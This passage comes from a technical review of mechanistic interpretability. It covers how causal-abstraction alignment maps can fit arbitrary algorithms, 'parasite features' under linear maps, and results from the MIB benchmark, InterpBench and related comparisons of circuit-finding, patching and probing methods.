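| Training continues to a very low error | No further change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

Fewer than 2% of the networks in the size experiment had exactly one algorithm-first mapping, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The true counts of circuit-first explanations are higher, because Méloux and colleagues kept the search manageable by considering only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

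In the circuit-first count, noise reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Selecting one circuit would therefore still leave most of the ambiguity.

### Why a flexible enough map fits any algorithm

A variable may not correspond to particular neurons. To find it, researchers use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of those coordinates between runs and convert the result back. DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

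Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow every reversible map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Each layer produces different activations for different inputs.
- At each layer, every possible answer has some activation that would make the network give it.
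- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map in two stages. Each input has its own activation, so the map can give each input a unique code and write a version of that code in every coordinate. Any coordinate we choose to call "the variable" then contains enough information to determine that variable's value.

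The second stage deals with swaps. Swapping one coordinate combines the codes of two different inputs, which never happens in a normal run. The map can therefore convert this combination back into any activation that normal runs don't use. The codes determine what the algorithm would output after the swap, so we choose an activation that makes the network give the same output. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists, and there are infinitely many, so there are enough for every combination.

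Whoever built such a map had already worked out the algorithm's answers and effectively stored them in it. This is the only reason the network gives the predicted output after every swap.

The first adding network is protected because it fails the second condition, since [4, 5, 6] and [5, 4, 6] produce the same activations. We can't count on this protection in language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs.

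The last condition means that the theorem doesn't apply to random networks that can't do the task. The evidence for those networks comes from experiments, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the theorem as a proof about random networks. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect object task and an algorithm whose only variable is the order of the two names. With a nonlinear map, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but their most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout training.

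A perfect map may exist but be hard to find. On the equality task, no map they trained scored much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input. They suspect the nonlinear map was too small.

The maps also failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training. A map that had found the model's own variable for name order should have worked for new names too. An ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

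### What linear maps solve

If we allow only linear maps, we can no longer build an arbitrary answer key. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and approached 100% only at the end of training, as we would expect from a good measure of the model's mechanism.

But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, which a linear map might miss. The choice of map also affects where in the network a variable appears to be encoded. In their small equality network, linear maps aligned much less well with the third layer than with earlier ones, while nonlinear maps aligned almost perfectly with all three.

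Researchers therefore have to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. The dispute over whether probes should be simple or powerful was about much the same problem.

Linear maps can also produce false explanations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the absurd hypothesis that a language model uses a person's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

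An activation with two numbers, g and n, can show how this hypothesis could pass. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The model chooses a singular verb if n is negative and a plural verb if n is positive, and doesn't use g for this choice. Both nouns are singular, so n is −1 for each.

A reversible linear map can change the coordinates to g and n − g, which are −1 and 0 for "man". Replacing g with its value for "woman", 1, while leaving n − g at 0 gives n = 1, so the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, but n changed only because n − g stayed fixed in the new coordinates.

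A DAS rotation couldn't do this, because patching along a single direction in this example can raise n by at most 1, from −1 to the boundary at 0. A rotation would have been enough if n had started at −0.5. *Parasite Features* proves more generally that linear maps can link two unrelated directions in this way, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

The paper calls the result a parasite feature. A slightly extended form of DAS found one for the gender rule in Pythia-1B. The extension applies a rotation and then a general linear map to just two of the coordinates.

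The gender rule is not a serious explanation, but the same method also found a variable that researchers had considered plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and one hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a 1. If it does, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64, which needs a carry, with its value from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in the *MIB* benchmark, but the extended method succeeded.

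Sutter and colleagues argue that this variable is also a parasite feature. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement, one direction could both separate the prompts and change the verb. Ablating the two carry coordinates left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after ablating two random directions. This is weak evidence on its own, because self-repair could hide the damage. They could also train other maps to use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. This is stronger evidence, because a real carry in the tens column always adds exactly 10.

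### From tiny networks to language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so we don't know how the counts in tiny networks compare with those in large ones. Méloux and colleagues also studied a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Combining any of these with the rest of the network, left intact, gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

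The effect of size in the table suggests that larger networks have more explanations, because they have more spare components. But learning several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, so a language model, which learns a vast range of tasks, might have fewer. This is only weak reassurance, because the reduction stopped being significant after four gates and never left only one explanation.

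Language models also contain the kind of redundancy that produces multiple explanations, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small. The carry result in Llama 3.1 8B shows that a false alignment can occur in a model with billions of parameters. We can't tell from these cases how common the problem is, but they make it hard to dismiss as limited to small networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should explain why.

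### Is there one true mechanism?

The strongest reason to expect one true mechanism is that a network performs a definite series of calculations on each input. If two explanations predict different results for the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong, and a better experiment could reveal which. On this view, the findings above show that the criteria are too weak and researchers should tighten them. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory in full, warns against "just-so" stories with no connection to a model's internal workings. *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, a talk on the same theory, calls for benchmarks to measure progress towards finding the mechanisms.

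Méloux and colleagues suggest that one way to tighten the criteria is to require full causal abstraction, which IIA implements only in part. An explanation would then have to account for all of a network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one candidate, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

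Another option is to require a clear location for each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of activations.

The stricter definition still doesn't settle the case of the second adding network, because both hypotheses satisfy it. The first assigns S to the first two units and the third number to the last unit, while its rival groups the last two units instead. We could reject both by requiring a single unit to hold each partial sum, but that rule would also reject the explanation of the equality network, where two units jointly represent an answer that the network actually uses.

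### Can several explanations be true?

Some explanations that seem to conflict describe the same process at different levels of detail. An engineer can truthfully say that a model was trained by gradient descent, by a version of it called Adam, or by Adam with a particular learning rate. Geiger and colleagues use this example to argue that a theory of computation should allow for several levels of description.

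They also show that two descriptions at the same level can be equivalent. For the equality task, one algorithm stores whether each of the two pairs matches. Another stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches. We can translate each exactly into the other, because we can work out the second pair's result from the final answer and the first pair's result.

The two algorithms give different predictions for what happens when we reverse "the first pair match", but both are correct because the interventions are different. In the first algorithm, the second pair's result is held fixed, so the final answer flips. The second holds the final answer fixed, and the output doesn't change because it copies that stored answer.

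The best case for pluralism is that such descriptions no longer conflict once each one specifies its variables and what it holds fixed. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that evidence identifies a class of explanations that the available experiments can't tell apart. They compare this to a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A new kind of experiment can therefore split a class that once seemed like a single explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies a related idea. It treats neither circuits nor alignment maps as unique, and compares networks using abstractions of their circuits.

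Even if several explanations can be correct, an explanation can pass a test and still be false. The gender rule is false at any level, because the model doesn't choose verbs that way. Méloux and colleagues also tried to rule out harmless differences by fixing both the behaviour to explain and the method of simplifying it. The related labels in their XOR network suggest that they didn't fully succeed, but explanations that assign the same job to different neurons still conflict about how the network works.

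### Is it enough to predict and control?

A pragmatist would say that researchers don't need to find the true mechanism. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model for answering questions about what a network will do, including what it will do after an intervention. An explanation is useful if its answers are accurate, hold up in new situations and let people control the network.

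Classical mechanics offers some support for this view. Its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two explanations of a network agreed in every situation anyone would ever encounter, choosing the wrong one would do no practical harm.

*The Dead Salmons* warns that explanations that fit the existing data equally well can make very different predictions about new data, so it is hard to know whether they agree. The nonlinear maps that failed on new names are an example. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that even people who care only about practical success need causal inference to work out when that success should carry over to new conditions.

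A pragmatist can give up on identifying the mechanism, but still needs the predictions to be identifiable. In y = (a + b)x, knowing that a + b = 5 is enough to predict y for any new x, even if a and b are unknown. But suppose someone wants to remove a, as a developer might remove a component that causes unwanted behaviour. The result will be y = 3x if a is 2 and y = 4x if a is 1, and the original data are consistent with both values of a.

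## Which methods do best when they are tested side by side?

A wrong explanation can pass a test, so a new method's success on a test its developers chose is weak evidence that its explanations are right. Researchers have often introduced methods with their own tasks, models and scores, which makes published results hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to set all three in advance.

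### What the benchmark fixes

Besides the indirect object task, the benchmark includes addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, school science questions at two levels of difficulty, and multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller models can't do every task, so the circuit results cover eleven combinations of model and task.

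Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, so two teams can't get different scores just by patching from different sentences. Developers can train and tune their methods on public data, but the leaderboard ranks the methods on a hidden test set. For the indirect object task, the hidden sentences use names and objects that never appear in the public ones.

The benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance, and the benchmark tests the circuits built from that ranking. In the causal variable track, a method has to find where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices.

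### Two scores for a circuit

A ranking gives a whole series of circuits, from the top 0.1% of connections up to the full model. Plotting the faithfulness ratio f against circuit size gives a curve, and Mueller and colleagues score the curve in two ways:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

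Suppose method A's circuits have an f of 0.8 up to half the model's size and 1 above that. Its CPR is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, and its CMD is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Method B's circuits leave out components that work against the right answer, so their f is 1.6 up to half the model's size and 1 above that. Its CPR is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.3, and its CMD is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. B is better at finding the parts that help the model do the task, but A's circuits behave more like the full model.

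Both scores give little weight to small circuits, which are the ones people can hope to read. Five of the ten sizes tested contain at most 2% of the connections (about 650 in GPT-2 Small), but they cover only about 2% of the width of the graph. A method whose circuits had an f of 0 up to 2% and 1 from 5% upwards would still get a CMD of about 0.03.

### Results for circuits

The table shows results on the indirect object task for the two models small enough to patch every connection exactly. It includes two variants of "averaged gradients". One blends the original and counterfactual inputs, as Hanna and colleagues did. The other is slower and blends the activations layer by layer. The learned mask is trained to switch off as many connections as possible while preserving the model's behaviour. Information flow routes use no interventions and score a connection by how similar one component's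 output is to the next one's input.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CPR, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 | CPR, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Averaged gradients, blended inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Averaged gradients, blended activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
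| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Averaged gradients with blended inputs did best on the benchmark overall. Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small, but on Qwen it did far worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they ran it on fewer examples to save time. They also point to a more basic problem with exact patching. It measures each connection's effect separately, while the test removes many connections together, so it can miss pairs like h1 and h2 in the toy network.

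A method can also do well on one score and poorly on the other. On Qwen, edge attribution patching had a fairly good CMD but a CPR no better than a random ranking's. The benchmark builds the circuits for CMD from the connections with the largest effects in either direction, and those for CPR from the ones with the most positive effects. The gradients may therefore have identified important connections without correctly showing which ones help.

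### Results for causal variables

For most variables, the benchmark scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the output the algorithm predicts. A learned mask selects which neurons (here, the individual numbers in any activation vector) or SAE features to patch. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the model's layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole vector |
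|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice, Gemma 2 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right answer, multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the right answer, easier science questions, Llama 3.1 | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| A city's continent, Gemma 2 | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Whether to carry a 1 in addition, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS did best in all these cases, and SAE features did no better than neurons. This is disappointing, because researchers train SAEs to find more meaningful units than single neurons. But the benchmark only tests variables that people thought of in advance. An SAE might still reveal others, and that would not raise its score.

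The average over layers is also more informative than the best layer's result. Patching the whole vector at the best layer of Gemma 2 gave the predicted answer on 100% of multiple-choice questions, but any model would pass that test at the last position of the final layer.

### The 2025 shared task and later entries

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes entries from three teams in the circuit track and one team in the variable track.

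Averaging the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask gave the best CPR results. On the hidden indirect object sentences, this ensemble reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.89 for averaged gradients with blended inputs and 2.39 for exact patching. On Qwen it reached 1.88, compared with 1.73 for averaged gradients and 1.20 for exact patching.

Another team kept the gradient scores but changed how it selected connections. It resampled the training data, discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples, and reserved a share of the circuit for connections with positive effects. Its CMD scores were among the best in most of its entries, but on Llama 3.1's multiple-choice questions it scored 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for averaged gradients. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections, which worked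 well on GPT-2 Small (0.02) but badly on Qwen (0.57). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

In the variable track, both entries added nonlinear steps to DAS during training. This raised average accuracy in Llama 3.1 from 58% to 70% for the variable representing a city's country. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, as when nonlinear maps found impossibly good alignments in random networks. However, the simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, so the gain probably didn't require much extra flexibility.

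Later papers continue to use the circuit track. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that *RelP*'s relevance patching had the best CMD on three of five Llama 3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scored about the same as attribution patching, with and without averaged gradients.

The choice between the two scores still matters a great deal. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares JuntaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components, with a rival method, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, which penalises overshooting, with an average of about 0.24 compared with about 0.92 for MAttr.

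### Patching as contestant and judge

Both tracks grade a method by patching activations from counterfactual inputs, so methods that use the same kind of patching may have an advantage. For example, when Mueller and colleagues ran edge attribution patching on GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03 when it estimated the effect of counterfactual patching and 0.29 when it estimated the effect of mean ablation. They expected the counterfactual version to do better because it more closely resembles the test.

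DAS is tied even more closely to its test, since it trains on the same measure the benchmark uses to score it. The hidden test set can expose a DAS direction that works only for familiar names. But a direction can also change the output through the wrong mechanism, as often happened in Liu and Chen's altered models, and the hidden test set can't detect that. The carry variable raises the same concern. Mueller and colleagues wrote that beating the low scores on it would require genuine progress. A more flexible map later succeeded, but Sutter and colleagues argue that it had found only a parasite feature.

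The circularity is less serious for some claims. For example, removing everything else is the obvious way to check whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. The scores also don't depend only on how closely a method resembles the benchmark's own test, or exact patching would have won on Qwen. But they are weak evidence that patching is better than a non-interventional method at finding a model's mechanism, because the benchmark uses patching to judge whether a method has found it.

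### Models with known circuits

Researchers can test methods on a model whose circuit is already known. Tracr, a tool from 2023, makes such models by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know which components carry out each step. However, most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, unlike those in trained transformers.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made more realistic models by training new transformers to follow known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the transformer. During training, they patched the component and the corresponding step in parallel, and penalised the transformer if its output differed from the program's.

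Components outside the circuit could still affect the output, so InterpBench also patched the unassigned components and penalised any change this made to the output. InterpBench has 86 models, including one that follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Compared with the weights of Tracr models, theirs are distributed much more like those of an ordinary trained transformer.

They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models and scored each by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. ACDC did best. It works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and discarding those that make little difference. Averaged gradients were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Ordinary edge attribution patching did poorly, possibly because the training had made the gradients very small.

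Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model for their benchmark, which lets us check whether a method that finds faithful circuits also finds the known one:

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
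| Averaged gradients, blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The two rankings don't match. Across all ten methods the benchmark tested on both models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.03. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but does worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit. Information flow routes did poorly on GPT-2 Small but find the known circuit as well as the benchmark's overall winner does. Searching with counterfactual patching also loses its large advantage on this task.

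This figure needs caution because exact patching strongly influences it. Without exact patching, the correlation rises to about 0.35. With Qwen, the correlation for all ten methods is also higher, at about 0.65. The AUROC column comes from a single small model. A random ranking should score 0.5 on average, but the three that Mueller and colleagues tried averaged 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. A good CMD on one model therefore doesn't show that a method would recover the true circuit in another.

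Testing methods on known circuits doesn't remove the circularity either. An InterpBench circuit is "true" because training made the model respond correctly to patching, so patching helped define the correct answer. Gupta and colleagues checked their models with other kinds of ablation. Only components in the circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but some components outside it also did under zero ablation. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

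The models are also very small, and each does only one task, whereas a language model has to combine many. They are difficult to make even at this size. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 further Tracr models and kept only the 8 that passed its checks. It also notes that no established method gives a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

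### When the circuit stays the same and the score changes

Circuit scores also depend on how researchers ablate the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they removed components or connections, what they replaced them with, and whether they did so at every word or only some.

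They then rescored the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Wang and colleagues had found to recover 87% of the full model's logit difference:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When Miller and colleagues also respected the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. They find this concerning because it is the version that best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed.
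- Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every word position also gave lower scores, and some combinations of choices fell below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

A circuit's score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2 / 2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower figure on their data.

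An average can also hide failures on individual sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's score varied widely between sentences, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A percentage can get that large when the full model rates the two names almost equally likely, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

They don't conclude that one procedure is right, because each tests a somewhat different claim. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit has to work that out to pass. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names.

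The same ambiguity affects models with known circuits. One Tracr model calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". An attention head in this model relies on each letter's position in the text, but the positions are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection that carries it has to be in the circuit. The connection can be left out when patching from another input, because the position information stays the same.

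An earlier study tested three search methods and found that they all missed connections. The methods patched in activations from other inputs, but the study graded them against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues instead graded them against the circuit that is correct under the patching they used, and made all three score connections directly. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when we know exactly how a model works, we can't say which components belong in its circuit until we specify what counts as removing one.

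### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A method could do well on all these tests and still find nearly the same circuit for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this problem in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, using six tasks that included addition, logic problems, indirect objects and science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for individual MLP neurons, using both averaged gradients and relevance patching.

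| Measure | Components, averaged gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, averaged gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

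Component circuits use mostly the same components across different examples of a task, but they are hardly specific to that task. With averaged gradients, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of the neurons that matter for one example matter for most others.

Ablating a task's circuit usually did more damage than ablating an equal number of randomly chosen units of the same types. Most of the circuits would therefore pass a standard test of necessity, even though we can learn little from the component circuits about how the model does one task rather than another.

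The component circuits overlap largely because they contain the same MLP blocks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. These blocks may do general work that the model needs for any text, such as turning words into a more useful form. If so, the methods correctly identify them as important, but it is a mistake to describe them as the mechanism for a particular task. Addition was the exception among the six tasks, because some of its components do seem to be specific to it. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

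SAE features didn't solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Li and Subramani also compared the two attribution methods directly. For the same task, the methods' component circuits had an average overlap (Jaccard index) of only 0.23, and their neuron circuits 0.16. Using averaged gradients on two different tasks gave component circuits with an overlap of 0.56. If every circuit had 100 components, the two methods would share about 37 of them on one task, while one method would share about 72 across two tasks, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

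Given this low overlap, what a paper calls "the circuit" for a task may depend on the method used to find it. The overlap doesn't prove that either method is wrong, since circuits with different components can both be faithful.

### Attribution, patching and probing on one behaviour

Circuit benchmarks mostly compare versions of patching, but Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) applied attribution, patching and probing to one behaviour in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *For What Reason?*. The models had to fill the gap in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning" with "able" or "unable". The right answer depends on both the verb and the linking word, "so" or "yet". After "She breaks rules", the answer is "unable" with "so" and "able" with "yet".

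SHAP, an input attribution method, showed that the linking word and the verb together drive the choice. Based on this result, Bhattacharyya and Wein chose to patch and probe at the linking word and at the last word of the prompt.

The patching and probing results for Llama broadly agree about where the model makes its decision:

- At the linking word, patching attention outputs changed the answer in early to middle layers. Probes for the answer were most accurate in layers 8 to 16, although a few attention heads as early as layer 3 were nearly perfect.
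- At the last word, patching a layer's whole output began to reverse the answer around layer 15. Probes became accurate after layer 11, and several heads in layers 13 and 14 were almost perfect.

The methods gave different results in the later layers, where a probe could still read the answer from most heads but patching the attention outputs no longer reversed it. Bhattacharyya and Wein interpret this to mean that the later layers mainly pass on a decision already made. That is plausible and would explain the difference, but so would self-repair or several redundant copies of the answer.

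Attribution patching gave less stable results. Bhattacharyya and Wein compared the 1,000 highest-scoring connections from prompts with worked examples to the 1,000 highest from prompts without them. The two lists shared 51% of their connections for sentences with positive verbs and 34% for sentences with negative verbs.

The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because SHAP determined where the other methods were applied, the main test set had only 30 sentences, and a probe at the linking word may partly be detecting the word itself. Nobody knows how Llama makes this choice, so even perfect agreement couldn't show that the methods were right, since they might all miss the same backup mechanism.

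*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison of linear probes, SAEs and two "lenses" on four language models, and found that their results can differ widely. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that normally produces the final logits, to show which words the activation already favours. The tuned lens adds a learned correction. The team used each method to try to make the models mention one of ten topics, such as yoga or coffee.

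The probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences, but changing activations along their directions was less effective than using the lenses at getting the models to mention the topics. The SAEs' directions were somewhat similar to the probes' but nearly perpendicular to the lenses', even when all the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that probes and SAEs may respond more to words already in the text, while lenses show which words the model is about to produce. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that what a truth probe detects differs from what drives the model's answer.

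The test again favours some methods over others, because it checks whether a chosen word appears in the output, and a lens direction is built to raise that word's score. The probes' weaker results therefore show that they are worse at steering a model towards a word, but not that they are worse at finding what the model represents.

The table summarises what each comparison covers.

| Comparison | Input attribution | Activation patching or estimates of it | Probing | Known answer |
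|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | No | Yes | No | For circuits, in one small model |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | Yes | No | For circuits, in small models |
| Bhalla and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bhattacharyya and Wein | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of them scores all three families against the same known answer, and no benchmark seems to do so. Building one would take more than a model with a known circuit, because the methods measure different things. In the toy network, a probe that reads x from h3 correctly shows that h3 contains x, but it would be scored as wrong on a benchmark of which units affect the output.

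## What tests should an explanation pass before it is believed?

Researchers don't have a known correct explanation of an ordinary model to check against, so they have proposed tests that an explanation should pass before anyone relies on it. These tests range from a comparison with random networks to mathematical proof, and each guards against a different mistake.

### Comparison with random networks

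In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures thousands of small regions, so some will match a given pattern by chance, and these matches can look like real findings unless the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons.

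In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from a neural network. They ran BERT with random weights, meaning it had learned nothing, on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe could still tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. A likely reason is that even a random BERT gives each word its own vector, so the activations carry information about which words a sentence contains. A word like "terrible" is by itself evidence that a sentence is negative.

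They propose a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B copies with fresh random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, p is 2/21, or 0.095, if one of them matches the trained network, and 1/21, or 0.048, if none does.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the third task, reading a place's latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The test therefore measured what those layers added, and the final layers passed.

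The test takes little computation for probes but much more for circuits, because researchers have to repeat the whole circuit search on every random network. Twenty networks are also too few for a strict result. Correcting for a search through BERT's twelve layers would require a p of about 0.004, and therefore at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues call removing such artifacts a very low bar. A property that passes the comparison with random weights comes from training, but the model may not use it. The comparison had the same limit for heat maps.

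### Resampling what should not matter

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information each part of a network uses. It replaces a part's activation with the activation from another input that matches the original on that information. If the part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

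Suppose someone claims that the network with output min(1, h1 + h2) relies on h1 alone. To test this, we leave h1 as it is and replace h2 and h3 with their values from randomly chosen inputs, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output is still 1 when x is 1, but when x is 0, h2 is now 1 half the time, which makes the output wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so we reject the claim. The better hypothesis that h1 and h2 both matter and h3 doesn't passes the test, because resampling h3 never changes the output.

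Ordinary patching can show that h1 affects the output, but this test also checks the claim that nothing else does. To use it, researchers have to write a hypothesis precise enough to specify which inputs count as interchangeable, then run the network on many resampled combinations.

A vague hypothesis can still pass. If someone claims only that all three units matter, there is nothing to resample and accuracy stays at 100%. The resampled combinations may also be off-distribution, as when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1.

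### Statistical tests of published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should depend on the circuit rather than on the rest of the model, and the circuit should have no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into models by hand matched these expectations, while those discovered in trained transformers did so to varying degrees.

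These tests can expose a circuit that looks good only because nobody compared it with an alternative. They don't check whether the description of what each component does is correct. A circuit could also pass without being specific to its task, like the component circuits that Li and Subramani found.

The usual way to check for superfluous parts is to remove one component at a time. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how this can go wrong with a network of six components and two binary inputs, x1 and x2. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The components are

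- v1 = x2
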